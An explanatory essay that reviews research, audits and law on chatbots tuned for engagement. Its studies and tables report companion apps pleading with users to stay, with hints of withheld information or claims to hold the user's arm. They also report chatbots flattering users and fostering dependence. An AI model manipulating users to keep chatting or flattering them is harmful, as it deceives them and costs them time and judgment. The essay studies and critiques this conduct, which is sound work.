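Suppose Carla talks with the chatbot about the bus lane once a week, and each conversation doubles her odds. If the effect doesn't fade, ten conversations take her from 60 per cent confidence to more than 99.9. If half of the accumulated effect (measured in log odds) wears off between conversations, her confidence eventually moves between about 75 per cent just before each conversation and 86 per cent just after. An experiment with a single conversation can't distinguish the two cases. It is somewhat reassuring that Conlon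 and Schwardmann's chatbot reduced polarisation more among people who already used AI tools at least weekly. But these people chose to use AI often, and they may differ from others in ways unrelated to habit.

Models also change quickly, and GPT-4o, which Rathje and colleagues used in their first experiment, is no longer in ChatGPT. But newer models still flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model and that newer models were not clearly more or less so. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini by repeatedly pressing it to accept wrong answers to factual questions. Its accuracy was 59.6 per cent without special instructions, and 81.9 per cent with a few sentences telling it to put accuracy first.

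All of these experiments used a model as its maker had released it or changed its behaviour with written instructions. None trained a chatbot on return visits and then measured its users' beliefs. Cheng and colleagues came closest to commercial conditions, because the flattering chatbot in their live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as leading products do. A chatbot trained on return visits might flatter people about different things. If people enjoy validation, it might praise their character and taste without flattering their political views, and an experiment about gun control would then find little change in people's beliefs.

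## Whether people endorse the use they are drawn into

A companion app can take up someone's evening without changing any of her opinions. For example, a woman might mean to chat for ten minutes before bed and still be typing an hour later. Whether the app served her depends on what she thinks of that hour.

Users endorse their use of a product if they approve of it on reflection and with the relevant facts. Suppose a user spends an hour talking to a chatbot late at night. If she says the next morning that she needed the company, the hour served both her goal and the provider's. If she wishes she had gone to sleep, it served only the provider's. Her usage data look the same in both cases. The facts matter too, because a man who discusses his restaurant plan with a chatbot may approve of the conversations until he learns that it praises every plan.

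### A user of two minds

Providers mostly use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who finds an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may love crisps, or they may have been hoping he would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would have been a safer sign that they wanted more.

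Kleinberg and colleagues model a person using a feed of posts or videos as two selves. The impulsive self continues whenever the last item appealed to it. The reflective self weighs continuing against other things the person could be doing, but it decides only when the impulsive self has lost interest. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The model can also be applied to a chatbot by treating its replies as the items.

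Let *v* be the average value of a reply while she is still getting something out of the conversation, and *W* the value of what she would otherwise do with that time, such as sleep. After each reply there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further replies are worth nothing to her, but each time there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self keeps her going anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness". If she opens the app at all, her expected session length *T* and net benefit *S* are

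$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the rest. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. She then wants ten replies on average and gains half a unit from each. The provider tries some changes:

| Version of the app | Replies she wants | Replies she doesn't want | Session length | Net benefit |
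|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer (*q* ≈ 0.93) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.80) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Moreish to the limit (*p* ≈ 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The provider sees only session length, so an A/B test would rate the second and third versions as equally good, even though one raises her benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. If the provider raised *p* to 0.85, her net benefit would be negative and she would stop opening the app. The provider would see one of its most engaged users quit for no apparent reason.

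Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a provider can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

Moreishness can come with something good, though, as a warmer chatbot may be both harder to leave and better company. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 towards 1 also raises the value of each reply from 1.5 towards 2. Her net benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions average 11 replies. Sessions keep getting longer after that, and when *p* is about 0.9 she averages nearly 20 replies and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a decent guide to her benefit only up to the peak, and the provider can't tell from session length alone when it has passed that point.

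The model assumes that a user can estimate how much good the app does her on average. If the chatbot has flattered her, she may overestimate this and keep coming back even though it leaves her worse off. The model also treats her judgment on reflection as the correct one. This is disputable, because someone who is embarrassed about confiding in software may later disapprove of an hour's conversation that did her good.

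### What companion apps say to a goodbye

A provider usually can't observe what a user would want on reflection, but a user who types goodbye has told the app that she wants to stop. Goodbyes are a good place to apply the user-versus-provider test because helping her leave and keeping her in the app call for different replies.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They found a farewell in 23 per cent of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12 per cent in two newer datasets. The rate could exceed half in the longest conversations, so the heaviest users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

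They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies to the goodbye emotionally manipulative, along with 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

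The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4 per cent, which matches the counts by app (374 answers out of 1,000). Including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent. An early version of the abstract gave the five-app average as 43 per cent, and the closing discussion still uses the phrase "nearly half".

These answers range from mild to alarming. In the largest group, about a third, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often say to each other. In about 50 of the 1,000 answers, the character spoke as if the user could not leave without its permission.

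An audit like this shows what apps write, but not why. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character's creator may simply have wanted a possessive boyfriend. The rates also fit poorly with what the companies have said about their aims. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, despite its published work on raising retention. Replika, whose founder says it doesn't try to maximise engagement, had more than twice Chai's rate. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people go politely, but besides its legal form, it differs from most of the others in offering one supportive companion instead of a cast of characters.

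### Whether the pleas work

To measure the effect of such answers, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it, which marketers call churn intent.

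| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Churn intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A claim to exist only for the user, and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
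| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five pleas kept people longer than a neutral farewell. The hint of withheld information worked best by a wide margin, producing about sixteen times as many further messages. Open begging was among the least effective and put many people off.

The researchers asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain why they wrote more after every plea. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but how much people expected to enjoy continuing stayed at about 57. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the companion.

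People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which counts against the view that return visits and longer sessions show service to the user. But people can endorse something they didn't do for fun. If Jessie had really had something worth hearing, it would have been sensible to stay. The questions covered only the moment of the reply, not whether people were later glad they had stayed.

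The content of the messages is more telling, because it shows that much of the extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message after a plea. In 75.4 per cent of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a character that had grabbed them by the arm. One wrote, "You can't stop me", and that message also counted as engagement.

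Unlike people ending a real conversation with a companion, participants in the experiment hadn't decided to leave. The researchers told them that their time was up and had them choose a goodbye from a list, so they may have minded staying less than someone who needed to sleep. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had thought guilt was unlikely to matter after such a brief acquaintance, and it didn't help explain the results. It might matter more to someone who has talked with the same companion every night for a year.

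### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

People can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much, as some gamblers do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can cause this. They worried that models trained to please people in brief exchanges may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection.

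Researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

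In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, but users didn't find them more helpful. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

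Kirk and colleagues conclude that participants' liking and wanting had diverged. They argue that this differs from a good marriage, where excitement also fades while attachment grows, because people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood, and their participants felt less understood as the weeks went by.

However, the changes were small, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People can be sad to lose a chatbot without having used it against their better judgment. The trial shows that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, which is a reason to doubt that continued use means endorsement, but it doesn't show that participants disapproved of the time they had spent.

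Providers have a reason to distrust first impressions, because ratings from one session overstated how engaging people would find a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. Appeal and attachment both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, so tuning a chatbot for how much people like it could produce a rather similar product to tuning it for how much they would miss it.

### Heavy users who are doing badly

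*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of 981 ChatGPT users by a team from MIT and OpenAI, found that heavier users ended up slightly lonelier and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. These findings appear to support the view that heavy users use the chatbot more than is good for them. Such problems were rare to begin with, and average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

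The researchers adjusted for how people were doing at the start, but an event during the month can still produce a misleading correlation. Suppose 100 people begin equally lonely, and 20 of them have a break-up in the second week. Those 20 talk to the chatbot for ten minutes a day instead of five, and end the month half a point lonelier because of the break-up. Heavy users will then be half a point lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started equally lonely.

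Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot. Those given an expressive voice version of ChatGPT used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. After adjustment for time spent, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent. This suggests that a feature can raise usage without leaving people worse off, but the adjustment removes any harm caused by the extra time, which is the harm in question here. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

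Settling the matter would take a randomised comparison of a chatbot tuned for usage with the untuned version, without adjusting for time.

### Approval now and regret later

Ratings seem closer to endorsement than time spent, because a user who gives a thumbs up has at least made a judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings of conversations with Claude against signs that a conversation might be bad for the user. The team included researchers at Anthropic.

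They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Relying on a machine doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she can still see the world accurately and act on what matters to her.

It is seldom possible to tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations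 about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average, but those who had acted against their own values gave far fewer. Some of the latter had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, feeling, as one summary of these conversations puts it, that "It wasn't me".

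The method itself produces part of this contrast. Expressions of regret were among the signs that a user had acted against her values, which helps explain why those conversations got poor ratings. Likewise, thanking Claude for opening one's eyes was a sign of having adopted a false belief. The more solid finding is that most people who had acted on such beliefs, such as by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, expressed continued belief and no regret. They might well endorse their use of the chatbot on reflection, because they still lacked the facts.

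The study doesn't show that anyone drew these people in. Users typically asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and some may have been content to delegate. The study also doesn't show that they would have rated a more careful reply lower, since they never saw one. But a company that trained directly on these ratings would be rewarding a kind of conversation that Sharma and colleagues have reason to worry about. An Anthropic reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did a little better than raw ratings would suggest. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones.

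### Whether retention corrects the problem

Some of this evidence supports the argument that users eventually leave a chatbot that doesn't serve them. The novelty of relationship-seeking chatbots faded within a month. Three of the five pleas made people more inclined to quit, and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users in the long run. The ratings reflected regret over a message Claude had drafted.

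But the hint of withheld information, which kept people longest, didn't raise churn intent. Suppose users chat for 20 minutes a day and 10 per cent leave each month, so the average user stays ten months and chats for about 6,000 minutes in total. Grabbing the user's arm adds 0.8 minutes a day, as in the experiment, but suppose it also raises monthly losses to 12 per cent. The average user then stays just over eight months, and the total falls to about 5,200 minutes. The hint adds 1.4 minutes a day and leaves monthly losses at 10 per cent, so the total rises to about 6,400. A provider that looked only at daily minutes would adopt both tactics, while one that also tracked retention would keep only the hint.

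The churn figures come from what people said about a fictional app after reading one exchange, so they may not predict what real users do. Curiosity would also presumably wear off if Jessie had one more thing to say every night and it was never interesting. Even so, it seems clear that a provider that aims for retention will drop only the tactics that users notice and resent, as with flattery.

In the two-selves model, a user leaves when the app does her more harm than good by her own estimate. The threat of losing her therefore keeps her net benefit above zero, but it gives the provider no reason to raise it further. In the example, she was only just willing to open the version with the longest sessions. If attachment grows while enjoyment fades, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, she may keep returning to a chatbot she likes less than she used to.

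Long-run retention is therefore fair evidence that users don't regard a product as bad for them, but weak evidence that they endorse how much they use it. A provider could get better evidence by picking some users at random the morning after they had said goodbye and kept typing, asking whether they were glad they had stayed, and comparing the answers across versions of the app. This would work fairly well for the woman who lost an hour's sleep, because by then she would know how losing the sleep affected her. It would work badly for the man with the restaurant plan, who would say he was very glad he had stayed.

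## Ways to rewrite the test, and what laws and companies already do

The user-versus-provider test gives unclear results when a provider wants people to use its chatbot but doesn't care what they believe. There are at least four ways to rewrite it. An evaluator could check whether the provider's goals change the chatbot's answers, whether the answers change with the user's opinion, whether informed users endorse their own use of the chatbot, or whether the chatbot does harm, regardless of intent. Lawmakers and companies have already written rules that resemble each of these.

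### Whether the provider's goal changes the answers

Under the content test, a chatbot is persuasive if any goal of its provider changes what it answers. The test doesn't require identifying a belief target or what the user wanted. If a company starts rewarding return visits and this leads its chatbot to praise restaurant plans, the chatbot counts as persuasive.

To apply this test, an evaluator needs to compare how two versions of the chatbot answer the same questions, one that the company trained and selected using usage data and one made without it. Usually only the provider can build both, so outsiders need a way to make it share what it knows. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with their chatbots,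 among other things. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would give courts and regulators a stronger power, letting them require a business to provide evidence of how it designed a practice and how the practice affects consumers, and hold a refusal against the business, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the text.

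California nearly adopted something like the content test. An early version of SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this clause before the law passed in October 2025. The law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if users could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator to act, and that New York and Connecticut have passed laws in the same area.

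In December 2025, China's cyberspace regulator also drafted rules that barred providers of humanlike chatbots from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The regulator and four other government bodies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company can easily comply with such a ban on paper, because it can pursue longer sessions without writing down that it wants dependence.

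One part of the proposed Digital Fairness Act does depend on whom an AI system works for. Legal 500 reports that if a trader pays the provider of an AI agent that shops on a consumer's behalf, the payment would have to be disclosed to the consumer. This is close to the original user-versus-provider test, although the proposal wouldn't prohibit the payment.

The content test covers too much. A chatbot may tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance partly because its provider fears a lawsuit. Another provider may check its medical answers carefully because accuracy keeps subscribers. In both cases, the provider's goals change the answers and the user is better off. It is also hard to say what the answers would have been without those goals, since the provider wouldn't have built the chatbot without them.

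### Whether the answers follow the user's opinion

The opinion test doesn't require knowing the provider's goals. A chatbot fails if its factual claims change when only the user's stated opinion changes, as when it tells Amira that the bus lane is safe and Ben that it is dangerous.

Detecting this can take many conversations, because chatbots vary their answers to identical questions. If a chatbot calls the lane safe about half the time, an evaluator needs roughly 1,600 conversations with each stated opinion to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A difference of fifty points would take only a few dozen. The evaluator might also miss flattery that depends on earlier conversations, since a chatbot with a memory can draw on opinions the user stated before. To catch this, the evaluator would have to build up accounts with different histories.

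OpenAI has a similar rule in its Model Spec. For objective questions, the versions published in 2025 say that the factual aspects of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The chatbot may acknowledge why a user holds an opinion, but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. OpenAI can change this rule, and users can't enforce it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to have broken the rule.

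A chatbot can pass the opinion test even if it praises every business plan or begs every user to stay. The test detects only one way a chatbot could increase usage, so passing it doesn't show that the provider hasn't interfered with its users' judgment.

### Whether informed users endorse their use

Under the endorsement test, a chatbot serves its users if they endorse their use of it. Anthropic uses similar language in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. The constitution says acceptable forms of reliance are those a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

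To apply this test to a feature, a provider has to separate the use that the feature caused from the use that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 people say goodnight to a companion app. If it says goodnight back, 10 keep typing, and 9 of them are glad the next morning. If it pleads with them to stay, 40 keep typing, and 24 of them are glad. A survey of everyone who stayed after the plea would show 60 per cent approval. But of the 30 extra people who stayed because of the plea, only about 15, or 50 per cent, were glad.

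The Digital Fairness Act would use a simpler substitute for such surveys, which is an off switch. Where a service encourages compulsive or excessive use, adults could turn off four kinds of feature:

- autoplay and other continuous content without regular breaks
- notifications unconnected to their own activity
- rewards for using the service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

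Leaving a feature on is weak evidence of endorsement, because many people never open the settings. Suppose 60 of 100 users would turn off a companion's pleas if they thought about it, but only 15 ever open the settings. At least 85 keep the pleas, including 45 or more who don't want them. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament object to the off switch for this sort of reason. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called it a "historic mistake", and the Social Democratic group wants addictive features to stay off until a user gives explicit consent. Such consent would be closer to endorsement, provided that the company explained the feature fairly when it asked. But users who never opened the settings would miss features they might have liked, so the number who turned a feature on would understate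 how many endorse it.

It isn't clear how much of this would apply to chatbots. According to Legal 500, the proposal exempts traders covered by the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety that covers AI companions and general chatbots. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* describes a narrower exemption, under which the KIDS Act would replace only the addictive-design rules that protect minors. If that is right, adults could switch off the simulated relationship in a companion app, though that relationship is most of what the app offers.

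Article 19 of China's rules also requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An exit button that ended the conversation without a reply would help the woman who wants to stop at bedtime, but not if she typed goodnight instead and the companion pleaded with her.

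The endorsement test does worst when users lack relevant facts, as the man with the restaurant plan does. An evaluator can tell him about the chatbot's flattery before asking what he thinks, but then has to decide what else to tell him. If he hears only about the flattery, he may become too critical of a conversation that also contained good advice on leases.

### Whether the chatbot does harm

Under the effect test, an evaluator compares a chatbot with a similar one that the provider hasn't tuned for usage. The first chatbot fails if it leaves people with worse beliefs or gets them to act against their interests, even if nobody meant it to. The best measurement would be a randomised trial that followed users for months.

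The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, contains a version of this test. Article 5 bans certain AI systems "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The words "or the effect" matter for a provider that is indifferent to what users believe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators widened the original proposal to cover unintended distortion.

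But effect alone isn't enough. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that all of the article's conditions must be met. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

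The word "purposefully" could make intention relevant again, and a fine may depend on how it is read. A provider might argue that its chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings, without anyone intending it. A regulator could answer that the article concerns techniques the AI system deploys, so the purpose might lie in what training selected for rather than in anyone's plan. Philosophers have the same disagreement about persuasion and intent.

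The requirement of significant harm excludes many ordinary cases. In the experiment on farewells, a plea to stay kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If it worked every night for a year, it would take up about two and a half hours of a user's time, which probably isn't what legislators meant by significant harm. The man who loses his savings has a stronger case, since the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the reasons for the ban, mentions financial interests as well as physical and psychological health. He would still have to show that the chatbot's praise led him to invest.

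The European consumer organisation BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble" in its report *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws with a lower threshold.

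The Digital Fairness Act's off switch would apply if a company intended its design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A company's own experiments could become evidence against it under a foreseeability rule, because, as National Law Review suggests, a business that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent will find it hard to argue that the effect was unforeseeable. Meta's and Chai's published A/B tests are examples of such experiments, although they show increased use rather than compulsive or excessive use.

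The proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that the category "only begs the question" of whether books and television are addictive too (ITIF, 2026). He adds that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause it. But people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder, so the lack of a diagnosis doesn't show that there is nothing to regulate. Grady is right that a regulator can't measure excess without some standard. Endorsement could provide that standard if use counted as excessive to the extent that informed users regret it.

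The European Commission already uses older law against addictive design. In July 2026 it made a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may violate the Digital Services Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and, except for the smallest firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, identifies several difficulties. Dependence may develop over months through messages that are individually harmless,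 so a provider could hardly observe it before release. A design that is fine for a 17-year-old may not be fine for a 10-year-old. The provision also doesn't explicitly cover training, which is where much of the chatbots' agreeable behaviour comes from.

The proposal would stop these chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Memory can deepen attachment, but Roeingh points out that a chatbot without it may miss that a child mentioned suicide the night before. A provider would therefore need to store enough to recognise danger without using the same information to make the chatbot seem like a friend.

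Lawmakers elsewhere have also focused on children and harm. Whitford (2026) reports that two Democrats in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July that would make developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* reports that the UK government has said it will restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots generally, not just on companion apps. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, and that it therefore makes little sense to regulate companions separately from other chatbots that people use for company.

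### Whether courts treat engagement as the defect

Families who sue chatbot companies often argue that the product's design was defective. This can help them in the United States, where a company may defend a chatbot's words as protected speech but has a weaker free-speech defense for a faulty product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks and the way the characters imitated people, so the ruling didn't establish that tuning for engagement is a defect.

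Character.ai's developer and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. A settlement gives the family some redress but leaves the legal question open. Other families, represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center, have sued OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o's flattery and its encouragement of dependence are defects. Even if a court accepted these claims, it would still have to decide whether the flattery caused the harm.

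The distinction between design and ideas is also hard to apply to flattery. An infinite scroll is a design feature whatever the posts contain. If a company trains a chatbot on users' approval and it learns to call their plans brilliant, the training is a design choice, but it affects users only through what the chatbot writes. A court that looked at one reply would see an opinion about a user's restaurant plan. It would have to compare many replies or examine the model's training to see the design.

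EU consumer law may not need this distinction. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", making explicit an interpretation that has developed under the current directive. The proposal would also prohibit interfaces that manipulate consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. Together these provisions might cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay, even if she never spends money, although someone would have to establish that a sentence in a chat counts as part of the interface.

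### What the companies' own rules leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to pursue usage for its own sake. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the assistant from treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which tells the assistant to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution addresses engagement more directly, saying that Claude shouldn't foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted, caring friend is.

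A simple experiment could check OpenAI's rule that facts shouldn't vary with the phrasing of a question. Anthropic's standard covers more, including a plea that contains no false statement, but applying it requires a judgment about someone's long-term interest. A model has to make that judgment from a conversation, often without knowing whether the person has other friends or needs to get up early.

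Both sets of rules mainly govern what the model does, and a company can comply with them in each conversation it checks while still choosing its models by return visits. OpenAI released the April 2025 update even though its Model Spec banned flattery. A rule for the company would have to cover how it chooses models. For example, the rule could require the company to reject any candidate that is more sycophantic than the current model, however many users return to the candidate. OpenAI took a step in this direction after the rollback, when it promised to let behavioural problems block a release. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept the promise, because they don't see the candidates it rejects.

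### What outside audits measure

Auditors outside the companies can see only what a chatbot writes, so they look for suspicious behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used other language models to score the replies. On average, the models showed the behaviour being tested 48 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3 70B tried to create a sense of friendship with the user, which the paper classed as "user retention", in 97 per cent of the tests for that behaviour. Sycophancy was the rarest category, at 13 per cent.

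These were mostly models from 2024. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a Claude 4 model, on 368 prompts about companionship. It recorded whether each reply encouraged the user to treat the chatbot as a companion or maintained a boundary. All the models encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained a boundary. Judging by Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, newer models have not clearly become less sycophantic either.

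Neither benchmark matches any of the four tests exactly. An auditor who counts friendliness as a retention tactic will mark down a companion chatbot for offering friendship to someone who asked for it. A low sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show whether the company selects models based on how often users return. The audit of farewells on companion apps comes closer to detecting a conflict between provider and user. Auditors could test other requests that reduce usage in the same way, such as asking a chatbot to help plan a week without it.

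### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five cases. A system "fails" a test if, under that test, it counts as something other than a service to the user. The pleading companion's provider has tuned it to keep people chatting. In the requested flattery case, a user has told a chatbot to take his side in a quarrel with his brother, right or wrong. The language app sends a plain message each evening saying it is time to practise.

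| Case | Content test | Opinion test | Endorsement test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear | Probably fails |
| Companion that pleads with users to stay | Fails | Passes | Probably fails | Depends on the threshold for harm |
| Companion that lets users leave | Depends on the provider's reasons | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Flattery the user asked for | Passes | Fails | Passes | May fail |
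| Language app's daily reminder | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |

The April update to GPT-4o fails the content test because OpenAI had rewarded users' approval, which helped make the answers more flattering. It probably fails the opinion test too, although a model that praised every idea could have passed. It probably also fails the effect test, but the reports of harm have no control group. Endorsement is the hardest to judge because many users ridiculed the flattery once they noticed it, while others campaigned for months to keep GPT-4o when its reputation for flattery was already well known.

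The pleading companion passes the opinion test because it pleads with everyone, whatever they think about bus lanes. It fails the content test because the provider's goal changed its reply to a goodbye. It probably fails the endorsement test too, since most of the people who kept typing in the experiment repeated that they were leaving. The result of the effect test depends on how much harm it requires. A regulator applying Article 5 would probably ignore half a minute of lost sleep, but one applying the KIDS Act might intervene if months of pleas made a child dependent.

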